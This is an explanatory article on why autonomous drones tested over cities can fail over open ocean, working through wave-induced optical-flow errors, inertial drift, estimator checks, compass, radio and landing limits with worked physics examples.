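# Environment shift in autonomous drones: why systems that work over a city can fail over open ocean

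## How autonomous drones navigate and what environment shift means

An autonomous drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that steers itself for some or all of a flight. Many times a second, its computer works out the aircraft's position and speed, identifies nearby objects, chooses a path and sets the motors' power. All of this depends on the surroundings. For example, a camera can measure speed over the ground only if the ground has visible texture, and an emergency landing requires a solid surface. Developers build and test a drone in particular places, usually over land and often in a computer simulation first, and customers then fly it elsewhere.

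Environment shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers built and tested a system and the conditions in which people use it. Moving from land to open water is a large shift because the surface has a different texture, motion and reflectivity, and the wind, the objects in view and the number of places to land also change. Some of these changes help. In its specifications for the Matrice 400, a large commercial drone, the Chinese manufacturer DJI estimates that the radio link reaches roughly 1.5 to 6 km among dense buildings, which cause interference, and 15 to 40 km in open or remote areas. The harmful changes are harder to look up, because a drone can depend on some feature of the land for years without anyone noticing.

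### One drone and one control cycle

A small, hypothetical inspection drone with four rotors carries a satellite receiver, an inertial measurement unit, a downward-facing camera, a height sensor and an object detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled photographs. This equipment is ordinary. For example, PX4, a widely used open-source flight-control program, often runs on a board with its own inertial sensors, compass and barometer. The drone has inspected roofs and façades over a city for two years without a serious fault. Its operator now assigns it to an offshore site with steel structures, service boats and open water in every direction.

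Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS and its European, Chinese and Russian counterparts. A receiver computes its position from the arrival times of the satellites' radio signals, and the error does not build up during a flight. But the signals are faint, and buildings or jamming can make them unusable.

The inertial measurement unit (IMU) needs no outside signal. Its accelerometers and gyroscopes measure acceleration and rate of turn, and software adds these up over time to estimate speed, position and orientation. Small errors add up too. Belfadel, Cain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optical Flow and IMU Fusion for Drone Horizontal Velocity Control* that the position error grows without bound unless other sensors limit it. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, causes a position error of 18 m after one minute.

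The downward camera can supply such a check through optical flow, the apparent motion of image texture. When the drone moves right, the picture slides left. According to *BatMobility* (2023), a paper on drones that fly without cameras, flow sensors remain the most common and cheapest way to steady a small drone without GPS, though they fail in the dark and over surfaces with nothing to track, such as smooth concrete. Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) is a related but more elaborate method. It follows distinct points in the image from frame to frame and combines their movement with the IMU readings to reconstruct the aircraft's path. Doing this 100 times a second or more strains the processor and memory of a small aircraft, according to *Low Latency Visual Inertial Odometry with On-Sensor Accelerated Optical Flow* (2024).

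Flow and VIO measure a drone's movement but not where on Earth it started. Map matching finds the drone's position by comparing a sensor image with a stored map or satellite photograph. It needs distinctive landmarks that stay in place. The Matrice 400 manual (DJI, 2025) sets much the same conditions for precision landing at the take-off point and lists a snow-covered field as unsuitable.

Suppose the drone is crossing a car park at 5 m/s, 10 m up. The scene below moves past the camera at 0.5 radians per second, and the software multiplies that rate by the height to get the speed. Pitching also moves the image, so the software first subtracts the turn rate that the gyroscopes measure. The flow sensor that Belfadel and colleagues tested gives a reading every 20 milliseconds in steps of about 0.0015 radians, so the motion over the car park comes to six or seven steps per reading.

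The next step is state estimation, in which an estimator, as PX4 defines it, combines one or more sensor inputs to compute the vehicle's state. The estimator is commonly a Kalman filter, which weights each sensor according to the error the filter's designers expect from it. In parallel, the perception system's object detector processes camera images and returns boxes with labels such as "person", "van" or "crane". The planner uses the estimated state, the detected objects and the mission route to select the next stretch of path and a speed for it.

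The last link is the controller, which in PX4 takes a target value and an estimated state and works to close the difference between them. If the estimated speed is 5 m/s and the target is 4 m/s, the controller tilts the aircraft back, and a faster inner loop converts the tilt into speeds for the four rotors. The aircraft slows, the picture changes and the cycle starts again.

Because the cycle is closed, a wrong estimate turns into real motion. If the flow reading on a hovering drone indicates a 1 m/s drift that does not exist, the controller speeds the aircraft up in the opposite direction until the reading drops to zero. The drone is then moving at 1 m/s, but the flow reading looks normal. Waves moving under the camera can cause this error.

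### Assumptions in the learned and hand-designed parts

On the example drone, only the detector is learned. Engineers wrote the flow equation, the estimator, the planner and the controllers by hand. Other aircraft divide the work differently, and some racing drones use controllers that their developers trained in simulation. Learned and hand-written components both contain assumptions about the surroundings, so either can cause trouble in a new environment. The assumptions in a neural network are harder to find because an engineer can't read them in its weights, as she can in an equation if she thinks to look.

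Belfadel and colleagues state several conditions for their flow equation: the height above the surface is known, the tilt stays below 25 degrees, and the ground is relatively flat if a barometer supplies the height. The equation also has no term for movement of the surface itself, which is reasonable over a fixed surface such as a car park.

The height sensor also needs a suitable surface. DJI rates the downward infrared sensor on the Matrice 400 for surfaces that reflect more than 10 percent of the light. According to *Vision Systems*, a note from the British safety-reporting programme CHIRP, water reflects very little light, and waves can distort what does return. The software multiplies height by image motion to estimate speed, so a height reading that is 20 percent too large makes the speed estimate 20 percent too large.

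Planning software usually treats locations as fixed. Radiance Calmer, a researcher who flew drones from drifting sea ice, describes uploading a grid of waypoints and finding that they no longer lay above the part of the floe she wanted to survey. The copter was flying at about the speed of the ice and made no progress across it. A drone launched from a service boat has the same problem if it returns to its takeoff coordinates, because the boat may have moved. Drones that start up aboard a vessel may also show persistent IMU warnings, presumably because the start-up check needs a steadier platform than a boat. DJI advises owners to hold the aircraft in their hands during start-up and then put it back on the deck.

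Fallback behaviour deserves particular attention because designers intend it for situations in which everything else has failed. Skydio (2026), an American manufacturer, explains in the manual for its R10 that loss of reliable navigation may put the drone in a mode where it no longer holds position and a pilot must fly it actively. If no commands arrive, the drone may begin an automatic emergency landing after a short delay. This is a sensible default over a car park, but over the sea it would bring the drone down in the water.

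The detector's assumptions come from the photographs it was trained on. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) warn in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that learned models often pick up accidental associations, such as identifying a pan by the kitchen behind it and missing the same pan on a sofa. If nearly every person in the city photographs stood on paving in ordinary clothes, the detector may respond partly to the paving and the clothes. It could then miss an offshore technician in a survival suit standing on steel grating.

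### Why a better simulator does not solve the problem

Much of the research on drones and unfamiliar conditions concerns the reality gap, which is easy to confuse with environment shift. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the difference between a simulated environment and the real one in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. The paper distinguishes this from the performance gap, which is how much better or worse a given controller performs in reality than in the simulator. Simulators often leave out IMU drift, GPS errors from reflected signals and the drop in battery voltage under load. A drone trained in such a simulator may therefore misbehave even over the streets that the simulator reproduces.

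If someone removed all of these defects and built a perfect simulator of the city, down to the gusts at each street corner, the reality gap would be zero. A drone trained in it would fly over the real city exactly as it had in simulation, but it would be no better prepared for the sea, because the simulator contains no swell, spray or horizon of empty water. The remaining difference between city and sea is environment shift, and simulating the streets more accurately does not reduce it.

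| Developed and tested in | Used over | Reality gap | Environment shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | Real city | Yes | Little |
| Real city | Real sea | None | Large |
| Simulated city | Real sea | Yes | Large |
| Simulated sea | Real sea | Yes | Little, if the simulated sea states match |

Sim-to-real transfer means using a controller or perception model trained in simulation on a real drone. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the target as "a similar real-world environment". The word "similar" matters to an offshore operator because a successful transfer from simulated streets to real streets is good evidence about the simulator but very little evidence about how the drone will perform over water. A simulator does not have to be perfect to be useful, since a controller that tolerates differences can still transfer. Domain randomization applies this idea by varying the simulator's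 physics or appearance during training.

### Three kinds of shift

Sinha and colleagues note that there is no generally agreed, precise definition of what makes data "out of distribution" for a learned model. For a drone, three cases are worth separating because they need different remedies.

Familiar inputs can appear in new proportions. The city has a river, so the detector's training photographs include some boats. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses 1 percent of road vehicles and 20 percent of boats. If boats make up one in a hundred of the vehicles and vessels it must find in the city, it misses about 1.2 percent overall, which raises no concern. Offshore, where boats might be nine in ten, the same detector misses about 18 percent, even if every picture is of a familiar kind. An operator who scored boats and road vehicles separately could have predicted this from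 city data alone.

Other inputs, such as low sun glittering on a swell, a breaking crest or salt drying on the lens, may not appear in the training set at all. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a bird detector trained only on images of land birds and then used on waterbirds. City scores cannot predict performance on such inputs because the city tests don't include them. The network still returns an answer, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch these cases by automatically flagging inputs unlike those in the training data.

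The hardest case is an input that looks normal but means something different in the new environment. Over a city, texture sliding under the camera at 0.1 radians per second is an everyday reading, and it means the aircraft is moving. Over the sea, the same reading may mean that the waves are moving, the aircraft is moving, or both. A check on the flow reading would not flag it, because the drone has produced the same value thousands of times. More such readings would not separate the two causes, so the drone needs other information, such as a satellite fix.

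Statisticians describe these distinctions using x for the input and y for the correct answer. In a covariate shift, the inputs p(x) change while the relation p(y | x) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In a label shift, the mix of answers p(y) changes but each sort of object looks as it did before, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the underlying process changes, so the old relation between x and y no longer holds. One offshore flight can involve all three. The boats are a label shift, the waves under the flow sensor are a concept shift, and sun glitter is a severe covariate shift, in which the new inputs fall outside the old range.

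### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a maker or operator claims a system works. Road-vehicle and machine-learning standards call it the operational design domain. DJI's envelope for the Matrice 400 includes wind up to 12 m/s at take-off and landing and temperatures from −20 to 50 °C. The drone's downward vision system requires enough light and a surface with rich texture, diffuse reflection and a reflectivity above 20 percent. The manual also lists places where vision may not work properly, including water, moving surfaces, highly reflective surfaces and repeating patterns, and open sea can be all four.

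Drones can still fly over the sea, but their operating envelope there depends on satellite positioning. DJI forbids flight over water without GNSS, and Skydio tells R10 pilots to make sure they have a strong GPS signal before crossing it. A drone that loses the signal low over a well-lit street can use its camera to hold position, but one that loses it over the sea is immediately outside its envelope.

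Published envelopes are not always consistent. On a support page for its older 2 and 2+ models, Skydio says the drone can fly safely over larger bodies of water, but further down it prohibits flight over any body of water more than 30 feet (9 m) across. Such a limit can come from how a drone navigates. Skydio used to recommend that owners of its earlier R1 model keep to rivers and ponds no more than 30 feet wide because the drone oriented itself by objects on either side, according to 9to5Mac's *Skydio R1 drone with Apple Watch control can now fly over water*. A software update later removed the restriction. It is unusual for a developer to identify so clearly what its drone relied on. The example drone's envelope may not mention water at all, since nobody has flown it there, and an operator could easily assume that flying over water is allowed.

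### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No single method can establish whether the example drone will work offshore, because that involves several questions. Physical analysis can predict the size of an error for any aircraft with a particular sensor before it flies, if the model of the sea is right. Statistical analysis shows how much two trouble-free years over a city can prove about a different place. Experiments that go from simulation to real flight measure how well training carries over despite the reality gap, mostly in surroundings like the simulated ones. Tests on recorded images score only the detector, and Sinha and colleagues caution that it is often unclear what such scores mean for the behaviour of the whole robot.

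Flight trials test the whole aircraft, but only for a limited number of hours and in weather the crew was willing to fly in. Tests before deployment can cover worse conditions, but only those in the test plan. Accident reports are the main source on conditions that nobody planned for. For instance, the crash of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity over nearly featureless sand shows that a carefully built aircraft can fail in this way. To learn how often such failures happen, an investigator would also need a count of the flights over similar ground that ended well.

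## What physics predicts over open water

An engineer can calculate much of what the example drone will lose offshore before it flies there, because each sensor relies on a known physical relation and the sea changes some of the quantities in it. These losses matter most when satellite positioning is missing or wrong. With a good satellite fix, the drone hardly needs its camera to navigate, so a bad optical-flow reading does little harm.

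| Function | Over a city | Over open sea |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Buildings block and reflect signals | Clear sky on all sides |
| Optical flow and VIO | Mostly fixed, textured surfaces | Moving waves, reflections or no texture |
| IMU | Drift, with several sensors to correct it | The same drift, with fewer corrections |
| Map matching | Streets, roofs and relief | Only coasts, platforms and turbines |
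| Height sensor | Solid surfaces that scatter light | A dark surface that rises and falls |
| Compass | Steel in buildings and vehicles | Clean in open water, disturbed near hulls |
| Radio link | Blocked paths and interference | Long clear paths, sea reflections, no mobile network far out |
| Wind | Gusts around buildings | Steadier, but often faster |
| Emergency landing | Roofs, parks and car parks | Water or a moving deck |

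### Optical flow over waves

The example drone computes its speed from a simple relation:

speed = height × angular image motion

Over waves, the measured speed is the drone's actual speed minus the speed of the wave pattern, so in position hold the measurement is zero only when the drone moves with the waves.

In water deeper than about half a wavelength, crests move at

c = √(gλ/2π)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², and λ is the distance from one crest to the next. Crests 10 m apart therefore travel at about 3.95 m/s. A drone that holds station on them alone drifts about 237 m a minute. From a height of 10 m, those crests cross the image at about 0.4 radians per second, slightly slower than the car park did when the drone flew over it at 5 m/s. Climbing does not help. From 30 m the crests cross the image a third as fast, but the software multiplies by three times the height.

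The drift depends on which waves the tracker follows. If it follows ripples 0.4 m apart, the drone would drift 47 m a minute. If it follows a long swell with crests 100 m apart, the drone would drift about 750 m a minute. Foam does not travel with the crests, because the water it floats on mostly moves in circles as they pass. On waves 10 m long and half a metre high, a patch of foam swings back and forth at up to 0.6 m/s and ends each cycle close to where it started.

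A real sea contains all of these at once. *System and Method for Navigating Over Water* (2022), a US patent application, describes a feature tracker that worked best on the finest details that moved together. If that holds for ordinary flow sensors, a drift of tens of metres a minute is more likely than one of several hundred. Either drift is enough to carry a drone into a turbine tower or away from its boat.

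Navigators in the Second World War used the same principle when they sighted the surface through a downward-pointing telescope to measure how far the wind was pushing their aircraft off course. Waves moving at 4 m/s would cause an error of 4 percent for a bomber flying at 100 m/s, but they would account for all of the speed measured by a hovering drone.

### Reflections, glint and feature tracking

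Flat calm water causes the opposite error. It reflects the sky, so the downward-facing camera sees clouds. When the drone moves sideways, the reflected clouds stay at the same place in the image, much as the moon appears to keep pace with a car. If the wind pushes the drone at 2 m/s, the flow reading may stay near zero, and the controller will then not correct the drift. PX4 accepts flow data only if the sensor's quality score exceeds a minimum. A blank surface should fail that check, but the sharp edge of a reflected cloud might pass.

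Sun glint combines the two errors. Each bright point is a small patch of water tilted at the angle that reflects the sun into the lens. The glittering area follows the drone, while the points inside it appear and vanish as ripples pass. Glint can also saturate the camera. DJI warns that the Matrice 400's vision system may fail near surfaces brighter than 40,000 lux, and midday sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux.

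Researchers have met these problems when measuring ocean currents from drone video. A team at Texas A&M University compared three methods and found that breaking waves and sun glare frequently disrupted the two that follow visible features, according to Ocean News' *Researchers Trial Aerial Drones to Measure Currents*. The drones did not navigate by the video, but a flow sensor has to follow the same kind of features.

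Visual-inertial odometry systems usually discard tracked points that move differently from the majority, so that a bus crossing the image does not distort the estimate. Over the sea, most points move, so the software is likely to discard the few that stay fixed, perhaps those on a mooring buoy. According to the patent application, SIFT and SURF, two standard methods for recognising the same point in successive images, fail to describe points on water consistently.

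A drone can compensate for poor visual texture by adding its own markers. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, built a drone system that releases markers on the ground or marks walls by touching them when its visual estimate weakens. In corridor experiments with five runs per configuration, the full system cut position error by about 35 percent compared with ordinary VIO. A marker dropped at sea would not travel with the wave crests, but wind and current would carry it away, and a drone navigating by it would drift too.

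Stereo cameras, which compute distance from two views, also perform poorly over water. *HydroMap* (2026), a study of mapping on inland waterways, lists low texture and strong reflections of sky, vegetation and structures among the difficulties of detecting the water surface in an image. Its software fits a flat plane to the water and keeps only points within 0.1 m of it. This is reasonable on a canal, but on an open sea with waves a metre high it would discard most of the surface, so a method that works on inland water may need redesign for the coast.

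### Inertial drift

The IMU works the same way over water as over land. What changes is how long it must work without correction. If an accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, the position error after a time t is

error = ½ × bias × t²

A bias of one milli-g, a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of about 18 m after one minute and about 1.77 km after ten, because the error grows with the square of time. After ten minutes, the speed estimate is also wrong by almost 6 m/s.

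Tilt errors are at least as troublesome. If the estimated tilt is wrong by a thousandth of a radian, or 0.06 degrees, the software counts about one milli-g of gravity as sideways acceleration. A gyroscope bias makes the tilt error grow, and the position error then increases with the cube of time. An uncorrected bias of 10 degrees an hour would again produce a position error of about 17 m after one minute, but about 17 km after ten.

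These figures are for a drone that does nothing to limit the errors. In practice, an estimator such as PX4's estimates the biases while satellite signals are available, so a smaller error remains when the signals disappear. A fixed-wing aircraft can also avoid integrating acceleration twice by measuring its airspeed and adding the wind it estimated before losing the signals. *GNSS-Denied Semi Direct Visual Navigation for Autonomous UAVs* (2022) points out that the ground-speed error then depends on how much the wind has changed, which atmospheric physics limits. The position estimate still drifts, slowly but unavoidably. If the wind changes by 2 m/s, the drift is 1.2 km in ten minutes.

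A four-rotor drone usually has no airspeed sensor, although PX4 can estimate wind from the drag on the airframe. Without a wind estimate or a usable camera, the drone has little to keep it from drifting. The DJI Matrice 400 switches to attitude mode when it has neither a working sensing system nor a strong satellite signal. In this mode it keeps itself level but can't brake or hover on its own, and DJI instructs pilots in the manual to land as soon as possible.

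### How an estimator rejects a bad reading

The estimator's main defence against a false wave speed is a consistency test. Before a measurement arrives, the filter predicts what it should be. It then squares the difference between the measurement and the prediction, divides by the variance it expects, and compares the result with a threshold:

(measurement − prediction)² ÷ (prediction variance + sensor variance) ≤ threshold

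If the left side is larger, the filter discards the measurement. PX4 lets an operator set the limit for each kind of sensor as a number of standard deviations. A limit of three standard deviations corresponds to a threshold of nine.

Suppose the predicted speed is uncertain by 0.3 m/s and the flow sensor by 0.4 m/s. The expected variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. While the example drone hovers beside a pier, its flow sensor switches from tracking the planks to tracking the passing wave crests, and the reading jumps by 4 m/s. The squared jump divided by the variance is 16 ÷ 0.25 = 64, so the filter rejects the reading.

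Suppose the drone leaves a sheltered harbour and the crests gradually take over the image. The filter receives one reading each second, and the error grows by 0.1 m/s with each reading. With these variances, the filter moves its estimate 36 percent of the way towards each new measurement. The difference between reading and prediction settles at about 0.28 m/s, and the left side settles at about 0.3, far below nine. After 40 seconds the filter has accepted every reading, and its speed estimate is wrong by nearly 4 m/s.

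The flight log would show nothing unusual. ArduPilot, another open-source flight-control program, records this test as a ratio, and values above 1 mean rejection. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, values below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors. Dividing the drone's 0.3 by the threshold of nine gives a ratio of about 0.03. The filter may also attribute part of the growing difference to accelerometer bias, since a speed error that rises by 0.1 m/s each second looks the same as a 10 milli-g bias. It would then carry a false correction into the next phase of the flight.

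A working satellite receiver prevents most of this because it supplies an independent speed that contradicts the flow reading. Spare sensors of other kinds may not help. PX4 can run several estimators in parallel, each with a different combination of IMU and compass, and pick the most consistent, but if they all use the same flow sensor, they all receive the same wave speed.

Rejecting the flow readings only delays the problem. With no satellite signal and no accepted flow readings, the drone relies on its IMU, and its prediction becomes less certain. Once the expected variance in the example reaches 1.8, a 4 m/s error passes the test. PX4 may also reset its estimate to match a sensor that it has rejected for long enough. The reset is sensible when the estimate is wrong, but over waves it would replace a reasonable estimate with a bad one.

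PX4 has a dead-reckoning mode for places where satellite signals may be false or permanently lost. In this mode, it avoids resetting to a satellite position while another source of speed measurements, such as optical flow, is still in use. If the satellite position is too far from the estimate, the software labels it faulty. This protects a drone against false signals over land, but a drone that had drifted with the waves for several minutes could reject a correct signal when it returned, because its own estimate would be wrong by hundreds of metres.

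### Map matching without landmarks

Map matching could remove accumulated drift, but only where the map contains distinctive features. In the 1950s, for example, Goodyear developed a guidance system for the American Matador and Mace cruise missiles that compared radar scans of the ground with scans stored on 35 mm film. An aircraft had to fly the route first to record the stored scans.

Later missiles used terrain contour matching, which compares ground heights with a stored map. The map is a grid of squares, each with an average ground height. As the missile flies, a radar altimeter measures its distance to the ground, and the computer averages the readings over each square. It then searches the map for a line of squares with the same sequence of rises and falls. A sequence such as up 12 m, down 3 m, up 20 m may occur in only one place, and a match gives both position and direction of travel.

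Over the sea, the map shows the same height everywhere, so every position fits equally well and a more accurate altimeter makes no difference. Waves vary in height, but they change too quickly to map. Designers had a related problem over land because early computers could store only small patches of terrain. Between patches the missile depended on inertial navigation, and if it drifted so far that it missed the next patch, it could not recover. A drone that crosses open water towards a mapped coast has the same problem. Its drift on the way has to stay within the area it can search on arrival.

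Matching camera images to satellite photographs has the same requirement, but it uses visible landmarks instead of relief. Coasts, platforms and turbine towers can serve as landmarks. *AUSLUN* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a sea-search system designed around the limits of visual navigation. Its drone stays at a fixed point low over the coast, where VIO can use the shoreline, and searches the water with a zoom camera instead of flying over it.

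Evidence from crewless boats also supports this. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) tested whether laser-based navigation improves when the software ignores reflections from water. It did on a calm river with plenty of land in range, producing some of the most accurate paths in the study. It made little difference in open coastal water, apparently because the software already rejected many of the false returns. The study describes water reflections as a secondary challenge there. Matching sensor data to the coastline gave much better results, which suggests that a shortage of fixed objects is the larger problem.

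### Recovering speed from a model of the waves

The wave motion that causes errors in a flow sensor's readings is predictable. If software can measure the wavelength in an image, it can use the formula for c to calculate the waves' speed and subtract that speed from the reading.

*System and Method for Navigating Over Water* describes one way to do this. The software uses a Fourier transform to separate the image into waves of different lengths, then tracks short and long waves separately and computes the expected speed of each. A still image shows the line waves travel along but not which way they are going, so the software compares the two tracked speeds and picks the combination of directions that fits the difference between them. Any error in the drone's own speed affects both tracked speeds and cancels out in the difference.

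A test of the idea used three minutes of video from a drone hovering about 120 m above the water. The short waves, 0.4 m long, should have moved at 1.55 knots and appeared to move at 1.53. The long waves should have moved at 6.08 knots and appeared to move at 6.02. After correction with the short waves, an error of 0.35 knots remained, which adds up to 32 m over the three minutes.

The speeds agree to within about 1 percent, so almost all of that error comes from direction. The direction from the image analysis differed from the waves' apparent direction of motion by 13 degrees for the short waves and 17 degrees for the long waves. Because the long waves also travel faster, using them for the correction would have left an error of about 1.8 knots, or 55 m a minute. These are the inventors' own results from one recording, made while the drone stayed as still as it could. They show that the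 wave formula holds well at sea and that the direction estimate needs to improve.

Streßer, Carrasco and Horstmann (2017), in *Video-Based Estimation of Surface Currents Using a Low-Cost Quadcopter*, used the same physics to measure currents. Their equation gives the frequency ω of a wave from its wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, the water depth d and the current U:

ω = √(gk tanh(kd)) + k·U

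The first term is the frequency in still water, and the second is the shift caused by the current. Fitting the equation to many waves at once gives U. The team hovered a consumer drone 204 m above the Elbe in Germany for one minute, divided the image into overlapping squares 8 m wide and computed a current for each. The typical error relative to measurements from a boat was 0.09 m/s, with no overall bias.

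To navigate by waves, a drone needs to find its own velocity. A moving camera shifts the wave frequencies just as a current does, so the fit gives only the velocity of the water relative to the drone. Streßer and colleagues knew that their drone was hovering, so they could attribute the whole shift to the river. A drone without satellite positioning cannot separate its own motion from the current's, and if it ignores a current of 1 m/s, about the speed of the Elbe that day, it will drift 60 m a minute. The patent application proposes to detect currents by looking for differences in speed across their edges, but a drone that stays inside one broad current may never detect an edge. A more promising approach is to measure the current while satellite signals are still available and assume that it changes slowly afterwards.

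The method also needs visible waves and adequate light. Streßer and colleagues recorded under an overcast sky in a wind of about 1.5 m/s, and they left other wind, wave and sun conditions to future work. In the Texas A&M comparison, the wave-based method did best of the three, and the researchers said it worked in most lighting. An error of 0.09 m/s, if it persisted in one direction, would add up to 54 m in ten minutes, compared with 1.77 km for the uncorrected accelerometer. Wave modelling is promising for drones, but good maps of water currents are not yet evidence that a drone can navigate this way in rough weather.

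### Height above a moving surface

A drone needs its height to calculate speed from a flow sensor, and height is harder to measure over water. Water reflects only about 2 percent of the visible light that strikes it straight on, and a similar share of near-infrared light. The Matrice 400's downward infrared sensor needs a surface that reflects at least 10 percent. Concrete scatters light in all directions, so some returns to the sensor, while smooth water reflects it like a mirror. If a wave tilts the surface by 10 degrees, the reflected beam leaves at 20 degrees from the path back to the sensor.

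Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has the same difficulty. DJI adds that the Matrice 400's lidar detects obstacles less well when the aircraft flies towards the sun or has water droplets on the sensor, both of which are likely offshore. Lidar errors have also been involved in delivery-drone crashes on land. Radar is better suited to measuring height over the sea, because water reflects roughly half the power at the frequencies small radars use. But when a radar points sideways, strong reflections from wave crests can hide a small boat.

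Even a perfect sensor measures the distance to a moving surface. In a swell 2 m high, a drone staying 10 m above the average sea level will get readings from 9 to 11 m, and the speed it calculates from optical flow will be up to 10 percent too high or too low. If its software treats the surface as the reference for height, it will command the drone to rise and fall with each wave. PX4 restricts continuous use of a range finder for height to flight over nearly flat surfaces, and by default it uses satellite height as its reference outdoors.

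PX4 also has an optional check for a blocked range finder, which compares the drone's vertical speed with the rate at which the measured distance changes. It assumes that the ground stays at a constant height. Over a 2 m swell with a six-second period, the surface rises and falls at up to 1 m/s while a hovering drone has no vertical speed, so the check could reject a working sensor. PX4 needs valid range data to use optical flow, so the drone would then lose its flow readings too.

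Waves don't affect the barometer, but weather does. Near sea level, a pressure change of one hectopascal registers as a height change of about 8 m. If the pressure falls by that much during a flight, a drone that holds a constant barometric height will descend about 8 m, which would take it from 10 m above the sea to about 2 m. Over a city, the drone would have clearance above the rooftops and a working range finder to reveal the error.

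CHIRP describes a DJI M300 that fell into the Thames in London in October 2024 while surveying the river from about 1 m above the water. The drone lost height after the pilot paused the mission to avoid a pier. The official record gives no cause. CHIRP's reviewers believe the barometer and the infrared sensor gave different heights, and they advise switching off the downward vision system that close to water. Their explanation fits the physics, but they cite no flight data to confirm it.

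### Compass errors near steel

A drone needs to know its heading to move in the right direction when it corrects a position error. Open water has no steel nearby to disturb the compass, but drones usually take off from a ship or inspect a platform. DJI warns that tall buildings and large metal structures can affect both compass and satellite accuracy, so the example drone already faces this hazard in the city.

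The horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field is around 20 microtesla at middle latitudes. If a hull adds 2 microtesla at right angles to it, the compass turns by about 6 degrees. A drone that flew 5 km on that heading without a satellite fix would end up about 500 m off course. Far from a compact steel object, the disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance removes seven-eighths of it. Close to a long hull, it falls more slowly.

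ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that its filter estimates offsets in the compass readings, which corrects for steady magnetism from the drone's own wiring. A ship's magnetism is harder to correct because its effect changes as the drone flies away. One PX4 setting uses the compass only to set the initial heading and then ignores it. That suits a drone whose motors disturb the compass in flight, but on a steel deck the drone would take its initial heading while the ship was disturbing the compass. A better PX4 option for ships is to measure heading with two satellite antennas on the drone instead of a compass. PX4 can also work out heading by comparing accelerations with satellite speed, provided the drone moves around enough. Both methods make the drone more dependent on satellites.

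### Salt and ice

Salt water can damage the aircraft. The Matrice 400 has an IP55 rating, which covers dust and water jets. DJI's *FAQ* warns that this protection may decline with wear, and the manual excludes water damage from the warranty. The standard test for the rating uses fresh water. Salt water conducts electricity, corrodes metal and leaves a film when it dries, including on lenses and lidar covers. Some drone manuals rule out salt spray.

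Cold makes this worse. Seawater freezes at about −2 °C, well within the Matrice 400's temperature limits, so spray can freeze on the drone even when it is flying within those limits. Ice changes the shape of the propellers, which then produce less lift for the same power and may vibrate. Vibration can also disrupt navigation. According to PX4, it is the most common reason for the estimated height to diverge from other sensors' readings, because strong shaking exceeds the range the accelerometers can measure. Low temperatures also reduce battery capacity, which DJI says lowers the wind speed the aircraft can withstand.

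### Radio links and landing places

Radio range over water depends first on the curve of the Earth. The geometric horizon between two antennas, in kilometres, is about 3.57 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. A controller held 2 m above the sea has a clear line of sight to a drone at 100 m up to about 41 km away, but only up to about 16 km if the drone is at 10 m. A drone that descends to look at a buoy can therefore lose a link that was strong a moment earlier.

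Calm water also reflects radio waves, and the reflected signal can cancel the direct one. With the same antennas and a drone at 100 m using the common 2.4 GHz frequency, this happens at distances of about 3.2 km, 1.6 km and several shorter values. Rough water scatters the reflection and weakens the effect. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) tests a search method on drones in real flight while simulating such a reflected path and making distance measurements noisier and less available. Because these disturbances come from a model, the tests do not measure how radio links behave offshore.

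A city drone may also depend on the mobile network. The Matrice 400 can carry a 4G module to strengthen its link, and it can receive position corrections over the internet. Both are unavailable far from the coast. An operator can instead use a base station on the vessel or, as DJI describes, use one Matrice 400 as a radio relay for another.

Landing is the drone's last resort, but DJI warns that the Matrice 400 may not be able to avoid water beneath it when landing. A ship is a better place to land, but DJI supports take-off only from stationary vessels and landing only on vessels slower than 10 knots, with a clear deck area 3 m square. DJI's boat mode turns off downward obstacle avoidance, so a pilot who then flies over land has to check that it is on again.

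Distance makes the choice harder. A drone that cruises at 15 m/s flies 10 km home in 11 minutes in still air, but needs 33 minutes against a 10 m/s headwind. A pilot who misjudges the return time over a city can land in a park, but open ocean has no such place to land.

### What gets easier over the sea

The open sea also removes some of the worst features of a city, and the satellite receiver benefits most. At ground level in the middle of a street 20 m wide, between buildings 40 m high, a receiver can see the sky to either side only above 76 degrees. Signals from lower satellites on those sides arrive late, after bouncing off walls, or not at all. PX4 lists nearby tall buildings among the causes of poor satellite accuracy. Offshore, the sky is open almost down to the horizon, and most reflections from the sea come from below, where a well-designed antenna is least sensitive.

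The planner also has fewer obstacles to avoid over open water, where there are no trees, façades or power lines, and a crash is less likely to hurt anyone. The advantage of having fewer obstacles disappears at the worksite. DJI warns that the Matrice 400's lidar and radar may miss moving turbine blades, and that its cameras cannot accurately identify large frame structures such as tower cranes.

Wind is often smoother over water than over a city because the surface is much flatter. Wind engineers commonly approximate the size of gusts, as a share of the average wind, as 1 / ln(height / surface roughness). The roughness is about 0.0002 m for the open sea and about 1 m for a city centre. At a height of 30 m, gusts are therefore roughly 8 percent of the average wind over the sea and 29 percent over the city, or 0.8 m/s and 2.9 m/s in a 10 m/s wind. The formula does not apply between towers,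 where gusts can be even stronger, or in the disturbed air behind a ship. The average wind is also usually stronger offshore because there is less friction, so a drone may fly more steadily but have less power in reserve for the trip home.

### How often these errors cause failures

These calculations give the size of the drift but not how often it will happen. A drone drifts 237 m a minute only if the satellite signal fails, the drone falls back on optical flow, the tracker follows 10 m waves, and the estimator accepts the result. The risk is a thousand times greater if satellite signals fail on one flight in ten than if they fail on one in 10,000, and an operator cannot use wave equations to work out which figure applies at a particular site.

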